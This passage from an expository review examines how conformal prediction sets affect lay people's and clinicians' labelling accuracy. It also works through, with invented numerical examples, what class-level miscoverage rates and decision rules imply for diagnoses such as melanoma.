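| Coverage of the top three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| *p*, top three better than no help | .1 | < .001 | .003 |
| *p*, conformal sets better than no help | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 |
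| *p*, conformal sets better than top three | .01 | .02 | < .001 |

Conformal sets made people more accurate than the fixed lists did on all three tasks. On the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. The advantage over fixed lists was between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations of participants' accuracy, a moderate effect. The advantage over no help was roughly 0.8 to 1.3 standard deviations, judging from the *p*-values and group sizes. The tests were one-sided, but the *p*-values for all three comparisons between sets and lists would still be below .05 if doubled. Cresswell and colleagues registered these comparisons in advance, but later changed the statistical test and replaced one dataset, which turned out to contain many texts in other languages.

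The sets did not reliably save time. On the names task, people with conformal sets finished significantly faster than either of the other groups. On the emotions task, the group without help was fastest, but there were no significant differences in speed on either that task or the objects task. A set shortens the list of options, but people also have to read it and weigh it against their own impression.

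#### Where the benefit came from

The researchers knew which conformal set each test question would have produced, so they could compare all three groups on the same questions. People without help did worse on questions with longer sets, so the questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for classifiers too. The conformal group had its biggest lead on questions with one-label sets.

On those questions, the top-three group also saw the classifier's first choice, but it was unmarked and listed with two labels that the classifier rated unlikely. Since a one-label set is a single confident answer, much of the measured advantage may come from revealing the first choice when it is reliable. The trial had no group that saw only the first choice. Cresswell and colleagues credit both the shorter sets and the uncertainty conveyed by their length. Their design can't separate the two effects,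 because every set that signalled more confidence also had fewer wrong options. A fixed list of three labels, with a mark whenever the conformal set has only one, would provide the same signal without removing any options.

Two follow-up tests with 150 more participants give some support to the idea that one-label sets matter. In the first, the researchers used the same classifier to generate longer sets for the emotions task, with an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For sets of the same length, people did about equally well in both versions, but the version with longer sets had fewer one-label sets. The 2.2-point drop is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

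In the second, they replaced the classifier for objects with a weaker one whose first choice was right 61.1% of the time. The better classifier helped people given conformal sets much more than people given fixed lists, even though it raised coverage by a similar amount for both. With the better classifier, many more of the conformal sets had only one label, while the fixed lists still had three labels however confident the classifier was.

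People with conformal sets did better than the classifier's first choice only on objects, where even people without help did better. On emotions, they would have gained about eight points by always following the classifier. The researchers had not trained the object classifier on that collection of photographs, whereas the emotion and name classifiers had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test questions. For emotions, "correct" means agreeing with the dataset's annotators, which gives a classifier trained on their labels an advantage.

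### A thousand labels and degraded photographs

With 10 or 20 possible labels, candidate sets stay short. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested a task with 1,000 labels, many of them specific kinds of animals or objects. They recruited 600 US adults through Prolific, all lay people, and analysed 599. Each participant saw one of four displays:

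- no help
- the classifier's first choice, with its probability
- the classifier's ten most probable labels, with their probabilities
- a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%, in order of probability but without the numbers

Participants labelled 16 photographs and could pick any of the 1,000 labels, using a search tool to find them. They earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary. The researchers had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, frost or snow effects, so these no longer resembled the calibration cases and the coverage guarantee did not apply to them. Half of each kind were easy and half were hard, meaning that the classifier gave the true label a probability below about one half. The classifier's first choice was right on every easy photograph, so the other labels in those sets could only distract people. Half of the photographs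 in each group had shorter sets and half had longer ones. Average lengths ranged from 2.6 labels for easy ordinary photographs with shorter sets to 90.8 for hard degraded ones with longer sets.

On the easy degraded photographs, people were right 89.6% of the time with the first choice, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with conformal sets. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, which averaged eight labels, the order reversed: 55.6% with the first choice, 64.5% with the top ten and 74.2% with sets, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the sets for hard ordinary photographs averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them was only 52.8%. The largest differences appeared on the hard degraded photographs:

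| Display | True label shown (shorter sets, average 30) | Participants correct | True label shown (longer sets, average 91) | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| First choice | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

On photographs where the sets averaged 30 labels, they nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help. On photographs where they averaged 91, people with sets did no better than people without help, and the sets' only advantage was that they did less harm than the other displays. Showing the top ten labels lowered accuracy by 22 points on these photographs, about twice as much as showing only the top label, which was nearly always wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw only the top label used the search tool more to look for a better answer. People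 who saw ten labels may have assumed that the right one was among them.

Set length can also be a poor guide to how hard a case is for a person. In the no-help row, people were right on 52.2% of the photographs with longer sets but only 23.6% of those with shorter ones. The classifier had the most trouble with photographs that people found easier, the opposite of the pattern in Cresswell's trial. Each group contained only ten photographs, so the size of the reversal may reflect which photographs were selected. But someone who had learned on ordinary images that a long set signals a hard case would have misjudged these.

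Over all 16 photographs, people's average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the classifier's first choice, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The classifier's first choice was right 57.5% of the time on the same mix of photographs. The two-point lead for sets depends on most of the photographs being degraded. Sets led both other displays by about five points on degraded photographs, but Zhang and colleagues found that sets reduced accuracy compared with the other displays on ordinary ones.

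Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, reports in a blog post that some participants faced sets of more than 100 labels. Coverage stayed above 80% across all the degraded photographs and was about 95% on the ones that participants saw. The team would have had to select photographs deliberately to make coverage fail as badly as the accuracy of the first choice did. The results therefore apply to changes that make sets longer but leave them mostly correct, and Hullman doubts that anyone could know in advance that a change will be of that kind. The researchers also used 25,000 labelled photographs for calibration, and Zhang and colleagues point out that training the classifier on such data might help more than the sets do.

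### Liking a display and deciding better with it

An earlier and much smaller experiment in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared conformal sets with the classifier's first choice. Thirty lay people from Prolific, in two groups of 15, labelled 18 small photographs, choosing from 100 possible labels. One group saw the first choice and the other saw a set with a target coverage of 90%. Both groups were right 76% of the time. On a ten-point scale, people with sets rated the help as more useful (6.94 versus 5.43) and trusted the model more (8.00 versus 5.87). Both differences are statistically significant.

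Sets may still make a difference, despite the equal accuracy. With 15 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, which is larger than the entire gain from sets on Cresswell's emotions task. The photographs should also have favoured sets, because for a third of them the first choice was wrong but the set contained the true label. In ordinary use, some sets would also have missed the true label.

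On the easiest third of the photographs, people with sets were significantly more confident (8.82 instead of 7.88) but no more accurate (87% and 90% correct). On the hardest third, they found the help much more useful (7.28 instead of 5.30), but accuracy was again about equal (66% and 64%). A person who gets a hard photograph wrong may still find a list that includes a sensible answer more useful than a single label that is obviously wrong. Trust and accuracy can therefore differ, so a hospital that chose software by asking doctors which display they trusted would learn little about diagnostic errors.

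Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch between ratings and performance. They asked participants how much of their possible earnings they would give up to use the same display in another round. On average, participants offered $1.70 for the first choice, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for sets. Each display had increased average earnings by less than a dollar, with sets adding the most at $0.98. Participants overvalued all three displays by similar amounts and did not notice that sets had helped slightly more.

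### Why the lay experiments disagree

The findings differ partly because the researchers compared the sets with different displays. Cresswell's fixed-length lists had no order or probabilities, so the length of the conformal set was the only information about confidence that participants received. Zhang's other displays included probabilities, and "mole, 96%" conveys the same information as a one-label set more precisely. On familiar and fairly easy cases, sets are better than unranked fixed-length lists, but they have not beaten the model's first choice shown with a reasonably accurate probability.

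The number of possible labels also affects how a set helps people. Cresswell's participants always had all 10 or 20 labels in front of them, so a set could help only by shortening the list or signalling confidence. Zhang's participants had to come up with one of 1,000 labels for a badly blurred picture. A list of 30 names could help them by including one they would not have thought of, because recognising the right name is easier than producing it.

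*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme simulated users. An expert verifier always recognises the true label if the set contains it, so the verifier's accuracy equals the coverage, whatever the set's length. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, so the guesser has a one in three chance of being right when a set of three contains the true label. With Cresswell's fixed lists for emotions, the verifier would be right 94.4% of the time and the guesser 31.5%, while the real participants were right 55.4% of the time. Moving to conformal sets lowered coverage slightly, which would make the verifier less accurate, but shortened the lists, which would make the guesser more accurate. The real participants' accuracy rose, so on this task people evidently had trouble choosing among the candidates, and the benefit of shorter sets outweighed the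 small loss of coverage.

Zhang's participants also missed true labels that they were shown. This accounted for 60% of the wrong answers that people with sets gave on ordinary photographs, and 80% of those from people shown the top ten labels. A long set takes time and attention to read, and someone may settle for a plausible label before reaching the right one. In another experiment with 600 participants, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that set length and the share of sets with only one label correlated with people's results much more strongly than coverage did.

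Conformal prediction nevertheless guarantees coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between that guarantee and decision makers' goals and strategies "murky", and the experiments support this. Raising the coverage from 90% to 95% helps the verifier a little and hurts the guesser, perhaps badly. Whether a real expert is more like the verifier or the guesser depends on the task and the expert's skill, so results from lay people may not apply to doctors.

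### Clinicians

Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, notes that candidate sets resemble the differential diagnoses doctors already use, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Hullman adds that the sets suit decisions about ruling a dangerous condition in or out.

The most direct test with experts is an experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either a single diagnosis or a set of possible diagnoses as advice. The group given sets was significantly more accurate, especially on complex cases (an effect of 0.53 standard deviations) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (0.67). Adding a written explanation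 that fitted the case improved accuracy further (0.62).

Neither Babbar nor Zhang found such an advantage over the first choice for lay people on ordinary images overall. Cardiologists can check each candidate against specific features of the recording, which makes them more like the expert verifier. For them, the benefit of having the true diagnosis on the list may outweigh having to read a few wrong ones. The larger effect among less experienced cardiologists fits this explanation if they know the signs of a condition but don't always think to look for it. The explanation is a conjecture, however, and lay people also did better with short sets on Zhang's hard photographs.

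The ECG experiment used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which researchers simulate some or all of a system that participants treat as working software. It is therefore better evidence about the format of the advice than about the sets a particular ECG classifier would generate. The effects for subgroups are also uncertain because each group had about 30 cardiologists.

A larger study gives a less favourable picture of lists, although its lists were not conformal sets. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*). The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. Some had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model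 released in 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses by GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% first on the list, 80% anywhere on it | 2.5 points (not significant) |
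| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

When radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they still gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was sound. When they saw only one diagnosis and it was wrong, they gave it in 25% to 31% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors assume a list of five is complete and stop looking for other diagnoses. Zhang's participants behaved similarly when the right label was missing from their list of ten.

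The list format may not be the only reason radiologists did worse with it than with step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-4 was right less often when it had to produce a list. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven of the 20 patients, and the right one appeared lower on the list for only three of those. Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. For these patients, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% with no help. However, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the list when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct.

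The list always had five entries, whether the tumour was obvious or puzzling. It gave radiologists alternatives, but its length didn't indicate confidence, as the length of a conformal set can. The experiment is a reason to be wary of long fixed lists, but it does not show whether radiologists would have questioned a wrong first diagnosis more readily if easy cases had come with one candidate and hard cases with several.

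The answer will also depend on whether medical classifiers can produce sets that doctors find sensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often included classes the experts considered unlikely. A doctor would leave those classes out of a differential diagnosis, and may stop reading the sets carefully if such classes keep appearing.

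A set can be too long to be useful even when there are few possible labels. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, applied a related method to chest X-rays, in which a patient can have several of 14 findings at once. The method limits the average share of true findings that the set omits. Keeping that share near 9% required sets averaging 11.6 of the 14 findings, which would hardly narrow the possibilities. The researchers settled for sets averaging 7.3 findings, which missed about 43% of the true ones. They then had a second model write arguments for and against each finding in the set, and gave the arguments to a "doctor" (two language models played this role in the reported results) who made the final decision.

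## What a miscoverage rate says about the case at hand

Suppose a doctor sees the one-label set "mole" and a note that these sets miss the true diagnosis 5% of the time. The 5% is an average over many cases, so it may not be the chance that this lesion is something else, though it is natural to read it that way. The chance for this lesion can depend on which diagnoses the set includes and which it leaves out.

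Researchers make this mistake too. Hullman and colleagues point to papers that describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the familiar error of taking a confidence interval's "95%" as the chance that that particular interval contains the true value. Statisticians call the guaranteed average *marginal* coverage, and coverage among cases of one kind *conditional* coverage. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data.

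### What the average can hide

Suppose 77% of the sets have one label, and 98% of those contain the true label. The other 23% are longer and contain it 85% of the time. Average coverage is .77 × .98 + .23 × .85, or 95%, so the miscoverage rate is 5%. A doctor who applied that rate to every set would be too suspicious of the one-label sets, which miss 2% of the time, and far too trusting of the longer ones, which miss 15% of the time.

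The differences don't always follow this pattern. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise seven skin conditions. Average coverage was almost exactly on target, but coverage was above target for one-label sets and varied considerably among the other lengths. The differences were small in the image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different conformal score. On 25,000 ordinary photographs, coverage was 96.1% for sets with at most one label, 94.6% for sets of 2 to 15, and between 97% and 98% for the longer sets they list. Without the figures for a particular system, an expert can't tell which set lengths have the highest coverage.

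Mehrtens and colleagues give an extreme example with two possible diagnoses. One system gives a single correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, a single wrong one in 10%, and both in 10%. Another gives both diagnoses in 90% of cases and a single wrong one in 10%. Both systems have 90% coverage, but every one-label set from the second is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore object to medical studies that use conformal prediction to pick out one-label sets as the reliable answers. One-label sets are usually more accurate, but only because the classifier's confidence is informative.

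Coverage can also differ between classes. In this invented example, melanoma is rare and the classifier is bad at it:

| True diagnosis | Share of cases | Class miscoverage rate | Missed, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 90% | 2% | 180 |
| Keratosis | 8% | 20% | 160 |
| Melanoma | 2% | 80% | 160 |
| All | 100% | 5% | 500 |

Melanomas make up 2% of the cases but 32% of the misses. The skin data of Mehrtens and colleagues had a similar pattern, in which the sets covered moles more often than the stated rate and every other condition, including melanoma, less often.

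An average like this also depends on the mix of patients. If the same software moved to a specialist clinic where 50% of lesions were moles, 20% keratoses and 30% melanomas, its miscoverage rate would rise from 5% to 29%, even with every class rate unchanged. Mehrtens and colleagues produced such a rise on tissue images by changing only the proportions of the two classes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a larger rise for five models that predict kidney disease. Four of the five reached their 90% coverage target on test patients from the original source. On a different group of hospital patients, none covered more than 25%, though a note on the screen would still have given the coverage as 90%.

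### When the set leaves out a diagnosis

A doctor worried about melanoma wants to know how likely it still is once the set has left it out. Three numbers determine the answer: the base rate of melanoma, π; its class miscoverage rate, *m*; and *f*, the share of other cases in which the set also leaves melanoma out. The set omits melanoma in a fraction π*m* of all cases where the patient has it and (1 − π)*f* where the patient doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

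**P(melanoma, given that the set omits it) = π*m* / [π*m* + (1 − π)*f*]**

In the example π is 2%. Suppose the set leaves melanoma out of 97% of the other cases. Among 10,000 patients:

| | *m* = 80% | *m* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas that the set omits, out of 200 | 160 | 10 |
| Other lesions where the set omits melanoma, out of 9,800 | 9,506 | 9,506 |
| Chance of melanoma after the omission | 1.7% | 0.1% |

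With the 80% rate, the omission lowers the chance of melanoma only from 2% to 1.7%. With a 5% rate, it lowers the chance by a factor of about 19. The average miscoverage rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a doctor who knows only that figure can't tell the two cases apart.

The class miscoverage rate alone doesn't determine the chance that an omitted label is correct, either. Moles have the lowest rate in the example, 2%. But if the set leaves out "mole" in 60% of the cases that aren't moles, a lesion whose set omits it still has a 23% chance of being one, because moles are so common. At the specialist clinic, where three in ten lesions are melanomas, a lesion whose set omits "melanoma" would have a 26% chance of being one if the miscoverage rate for melanoma were 80%.

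Lowering the rate for a class usually means listing that class more often, including in cases where that class is wrong. If *f* fell from 97% to 70% along with the lower rate, the chance of melanoma after an omission would still be only about 0.15%. But a listing would raise the chance of melanoma from 2% to only 6%, compared with 39% at *f* = 97%, and the doctor would see many more false alarms.

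With the simplest conformal score and the earlier cut-off of .30, if the set omits melanoma, the classifier also gave it a probability below .30. If the classifier's probabilities are trustworthy, the chance that this lesion is melanoma is below .30. The chance that the set is wrong can still be above .30, because the probabilities of the omitted labels add up. For the earlier lesion with probabilities of .34, .22, .22 and .22, the set containing only "mole" would have a 66% chance of being wrong.

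### The expert's own evidence

Doctors rarely start from the base rate, since they have examined the patient. Suppose a patient says the lesion has changed quickly, and such reports are ten times as common with melanoma as with other diagnoses. The report raises the chance of melanoma from 2% to 17%. If the set then omits melanoma, the chance falls to 14% with the 80% class miscoverage rate and to 1% with the 5% rate.

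The calculation multiplies the two pieces of evidence, which is correct only if they are independent given the diagnosis. Independence is plausible for information the classifier was not given, such as the patient's account, but much less plausible when the doctor has looked at the same photograph and found nothing suspicious. The classifier may have omitted melanoma because of the same reassuring features, so multiplying would count them twice.

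The doctor needs the omission rates among lesions that look like this one. Suppose the classifier is good at most melanomas but omits the melanoma label for 95% of those that lack pigment and for 97% of harmless unpigmented lesions. If a lesion is unpigmented, the doctor learns almost nothing from the omission, even if the omission rate over all melanomas is 5%.

Hullman and colleagues treat the expert's private information as the main difficulty for any display of uncertainty. A probability that is right on average for photographs like this one may be wrong once the patient's history is taken into account. The loss from trusting it is greatest when the private information determines the correct label and the photograph shows nothing useful. The ideal signal would be a probability that is correct given both the expert's prediction and the model's.

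### What a person might do with a set

Even an expert who knows every relevant rate needs a way to use the set to make a choice. Hullman and colleagues formalise several, and use an example with three states, here called diagnoses A, B and C, with base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The software shows the set "B or C" with a stated coverage of 95%. To work out what a fully informed person would believe, suppose also that this set appears in 4% of A cases, 9% of B cases and 30% of C cases.

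| How the person uses "B or C" | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% | A |
| Gives the set 95% and divides that by base rates | 5% | 63% | 32% | B |
| Treats the listed labels as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% | B or C |
| Knows how often this set accompanies each diagnosis | 20% | 30% | 50% | C |

The second strategy gives the wrong answer here, though it is a natural way to use the stated rate. It assumes that the 95% applies to this set, which actually misses 20% of the time, and that the set carries no information about B relative to C. The third strategy ignores the small chance that the set is wrong. The fourth is the best possible strategy using the set alone, but it requires a long record of sets and outcomes. Someone with such a record wouldn't need the stated coverage, because the record shows how often each set is wrong.

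Hullman and colleagues describe other ways a person might use the set of candidate labels, such as giving some credence to unlisted labels that resemble the listed ones, or saving attention by examining only a few candidates closely. They add that someone who fully understood how a patient's features relate to the diagnosis would gain nothing from the set. Strategies that misuse the set can do better or worse than ignoring it, depending on the setting.

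People use prediction sets in different ways. Of the 150 lay participants who saw conformal sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% said they looked at the set first and then checked it against their own judgement. About 23% said they formed a view first and then checked whether the set agreed, and 10% said they used the set only when the photograph was too hard.

The same set with the same coverage can therefore lead to good or bad decisions. De Toni and colleagues used simulations to compare conformal sets with sets from their own method. In the few settings where the conformal sets had higher coverage, the simulated experts were less accurate when using them.

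### What a calibrated probability would add

Accuracy is also the wrong target when some mistakes are much worse than others. Consider a doctor with three options and these losses, in arbitrary units:

| | Harmless lesion | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure the patient | 0 | 100 |
| Review in three months | 1 | 30 |
| Biopsy now | 5 | 5 |

A probability is *calibrated* if, among cases given 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive. With a calibrated probability of melanoma, the doctor can work out which option has the lowest average loss. Reassurance is best below 1.4%, review between 1.4% and 13.8%, and biopsy above that. In the earlier cases where the set omitted melanoma, the chance of melanoma was 1.7% with one system and 0.1% with the other. The doctor should therefore choose review for the first patient and reassurance for the second, even though neither set includes melanoma and both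 systems could have the same average coverage.

The set "mole or melanoma" doesn't allow this calculation, because the probability of melanoma might be 5%, which calls for a review, or 40%, which calls for a biopsy. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a person who wants the best average result has no single best procedure for using a conformal set.

However, neural networks often produce scores that aren't calibrated, and the data needed to calibrate a full set of class probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes. Conformal prediction needs much less data, which is a good reason to use it when there are hundreds of labels, but a weaker one when the decision depends on a single diagnosis, such as melanoma.

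### Rules for cautious decision-makers

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) responds to the complaint that sets don't determine decisions. It considers someone who wants to promise a minimum result for each case, rather than get the best average outcome, and to break that promise in at most, say, 5% of cases. Within that limit, they want the promised minimum to be as high as possible on average.

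Kiyani and colleagues prove that this person, given only a set with guaranteed average coverage, should choose the action whose worst outcome over the listed labels is least bad. They also prove that applying this rule to suitably designed sets can always produce the best policy of this kind, so communicating through sets loses nothing. Calibrated probabilities play the same role for people who want the best average outcome.

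With the losses above, the set "mole or melanoma" leads to a biopsy, because the worst loss from a biopsy is 5, compared with 30 for review and 100 for reassurance. The set "mole" leads to reassurance, with a loss of 0. The rule is easy to follow and needs no probabilities. It is probably close to what doctors do for diseases where they already plan around the worst plausible diagnosis.

But the result depends on what the person wants and on how the software builds the sets. The cautious person ignores how bad the outcome is in the 5% of cases where the promise fails, so a missed melanoma there counts no more than a minor disappointment. The best sets also depend on the losses, so a doctor and an insurer would need different sets for the same photograph. Software generally can't produce these sets by thresholding an ordinary conformal score. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information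 Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows that the simplest conformal sets are optimal for a particular decision problem, provided that the predicted probabilities are right. In that problem, each listed label adds one unit of loss, and leaving out the true label adds a fixed penalty. With a cut-off of .30, the penalty is 3.3 units whether the omitted label is a melanoma or a mole.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the cautious person's promise with average loss, which remains sensitive to rare disasters. They ask what the average loss of an action could be at worst if all anyone knows is that the set contains the truth with probability 1 − α. The answer is

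**worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)**

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. For the set "mole" and α = 5%, reassurance scores 5, review 2.45 and biopsy 5, so the doctor should arrange a review. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues would send the patient home. At α = 1%, reassurance scores 1 and review 1.29, and the two rules agree.

This is the clearest use for a stated miscoverage rate, since the number can change the decision. However, Wang and Dobriban derive the rule by assuming that the rate holds for each case separately, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee. They apply it to sets with ordinary average coverage, and report fewer critical mistakes in medical diagnosis tests than with the pure worst-case rule. The rule also assigns the entire 5% to the worst omitted diagnosis. In the three-diagnosis example, the real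 chance of melanoma after an omission was 1.7% or 0.1%, so a doctor who knew the class rates could be less pessimistic, and at 0.1% wouldn't need the review.

An average guarantee can also hide a high failure rate for one action. Suppose doctors following the worst-case rule reassure 90% of patients and send the other 10% to surgery. The guarantee fails for 2% of the reassured patients and 32% of the surgery patients. The overall failure rate is only 5%, but the rate for surgery is unacceptable. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani et al., 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is difficult because the sets determine the actions, so changing the sets can move patients from one action to another. The paper's method keeps the guarantee for each action in a finite list, but it may choose a safe default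 more often than the best possible policy would.

All of these rules rely on the assumption that the true label stays the same whatever the doctor does. That assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for recovery, which depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own set of possible outcomes and examines which guarantee would justify choosing an action by its worst possible outcome.

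These results are about ideal decision-makers. Hullman and colleagues doubt that people can confidently rank actions by their worst case when they first see a set, though gathering more information may help.

### Whether people use the stated rate

The trial by Cresswell and colleagues offers some evidence of how people actually behave. Its lay participants saw the coverage on screen in words such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. This wording presents an average as though it applied to the question at hand. Participants could choose any label, and the researchers counted how often they picked one from the set or list.

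| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated coverage | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Conformal sets: actual coverage | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Conformal sets: answers chosen from the set | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Top three: actual coverage | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Top three: answers chosen from the list | 97% | 94% | 99% |

People chose a label from the conformal set at almost exactly the stated coverage rate, and from the top-three list somewhat more often. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of conformal sets may make it clearer when to trust them.

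The contrast with the top-three lists is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated the stated rate from calibration cases, but on the test questions the lists contained the true label more often than that rate implied. For emotions, people chose from the list 94% of the time and it contained the true label 94.4% of the time, so by that standard they didn't over-rely on it. For names, over-reliance was about the same with lists as with sets. It was noticeably larger with lists only in the objects task, at 2 points compared with 1 for sets.

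The match also doesn't show that people used the rate. Someone who ignored both the rate and the set, but always knew the answer, would choose from the set as often as it contained the truth. Participants weren't that accurate, especially on emotions, but their own knowledge could still explain part of the match. They could also have learned from the feedback after each question that the sets were usually, but not always, right. At 92% coverage, fifty questions include about four misses, which is enough to learn that but too few to distinguish 92% from 96%. No group saw the same sets without the rate, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

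If the sets contain the correct label 92% of the time, a person with no other evidence should choose from the set every time, so matching the miscoverage rate isn't a sensible goal. Going outside the set on 8% of questions helps only if the set is wrong on those questions, and the totals don't show whether it was.

One follow-up test comes closer to varying the rate. When Cresswell and colleagues used a weaker classifier for objects, the stated coverage fell to about 80%, and the share of answers chosen from the sets again stayed close to actual coverage. But the sets also contained the right label less often. People were better than either classifier at naming these objects, so they could often see that the right label was missing and would have gone outside the set more often even without being told a number.

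The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on sets can change even when coverage stays the same. Coverage was 95% for both ordinary and degraded photographs. Among participants with conformal sets, 90% chose all four of their labels for ordinary photographs from the sets, but only 48% did so for all 12 degraded photographs. Participants had more chances to choose a label outside the set with 12 photographs than with four, but if they had done so at the same rate, about 73% would still have chosen every label from the sets. They evidently responded to something other than coverage, perhaps the length of the sets or how poorly they could see the picture.

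No published experiment seems to have changed the stated rate while keeping the sets the same, or deliberately shown people a false rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* reports a later trial in which participants saw a single figure of about 90%, although coverage differed by 11.4 points between age groups. The stated rate was therefore inaccurate for some photographs, but those photographs also differed in difficulty and set size. Zhang and colleagues call for studies in which coverage falls below the stated rate to varying degrees. Realistic material for such a study already exists, because coverage ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another across the full set of degraded photographs from which they drew their test images.

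The missing experiment would show participants the same cases and the same sets of candidate labels, with a stated miscoverage rate of 1%, 5% or 20%, or no stated rate, and would give no feedback after each answer. If people use the number, those who see 20% should choose a label outside the set more often than those who see 1%. Another group could see the class miscoverage rate for a dangerous diagnosis that the set omits, to test whether people can use it to make the inference that the average rate doesn't support.

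## Miscoverage rates by class and by group

Unequal class rates can affect people's answers even when people aren't told the rates. In the object task of the 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants saw one coverage figure for all 20 kinds of object, although the classifier's accuracy varied widely between kinds, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points compared with 7.8 for people working alone. Lay people with conformal sets tended to be less accurate than lay people without help on the objects the classifier did badly on, which were bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. The sets tended to help on objects where the classifier beat unaided people, such as candles and sandals, and people using them were sometimes more accurate than both the classifier and unaided people. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and each group gave only about 250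 answers per kind of object, so a gap of five points on any one kind could be due to chance.

If a hospital's sets miss some diagnoses more often than others, the hospital can keep the sets and tell the doctor each diagnosis's miscoverage rate, or rebuild the sets so that the rates are equal. Reporting the rates keeps the sets short, but someone has to measure the rates and the doctor has to know how to use them. Rebuilding usually makes the sets longer, but the doctor doesn't have to do anything extra.

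### Telling the expert each class's rate

The miscoverage rates that matter most are often the hardest to measure. Suppose the calibration cases include 12 melanomas and the sets miss two of them. The measured miscoverage rate is 17%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%. With the base rate and omission rate from the earlier three-diagnosis example, the chance of melanoma after an omission would be 0.04% at the low end of that interval and 1% at the high end. If the sets missed none of the 12 melanomas, the interval would still extend to 26%. To measure a rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 220 melanomas, which means labelling about 11,000 lesions if melanomas are 2% of cases.

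A list of rates for many classes will also include some that look bad by chance. If a system had 20 classes with 12 cases each, and a true miscoverage rate of 5% for every class, an average of two or three classes would still show two or more misses. A doctor who distrusted the sets for those classes would be reacting to noise. Showing the counts ("missed 2 of 12 melanomas") would at least let the doctor see how little data there is.

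With hundreds of classes, most miscoverage rates are practically unknown because most classes have too few test examples. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* uses two collections of nature photographs, Pl@ntNet-300K, with 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, with 8,142 species. Fewer than ten test photographs are available for 69% of the species in the first and 90% in the second. To measure coverage for individual species, the researchers had to cut the collections down to species for which they could set aside 100 test photographs.

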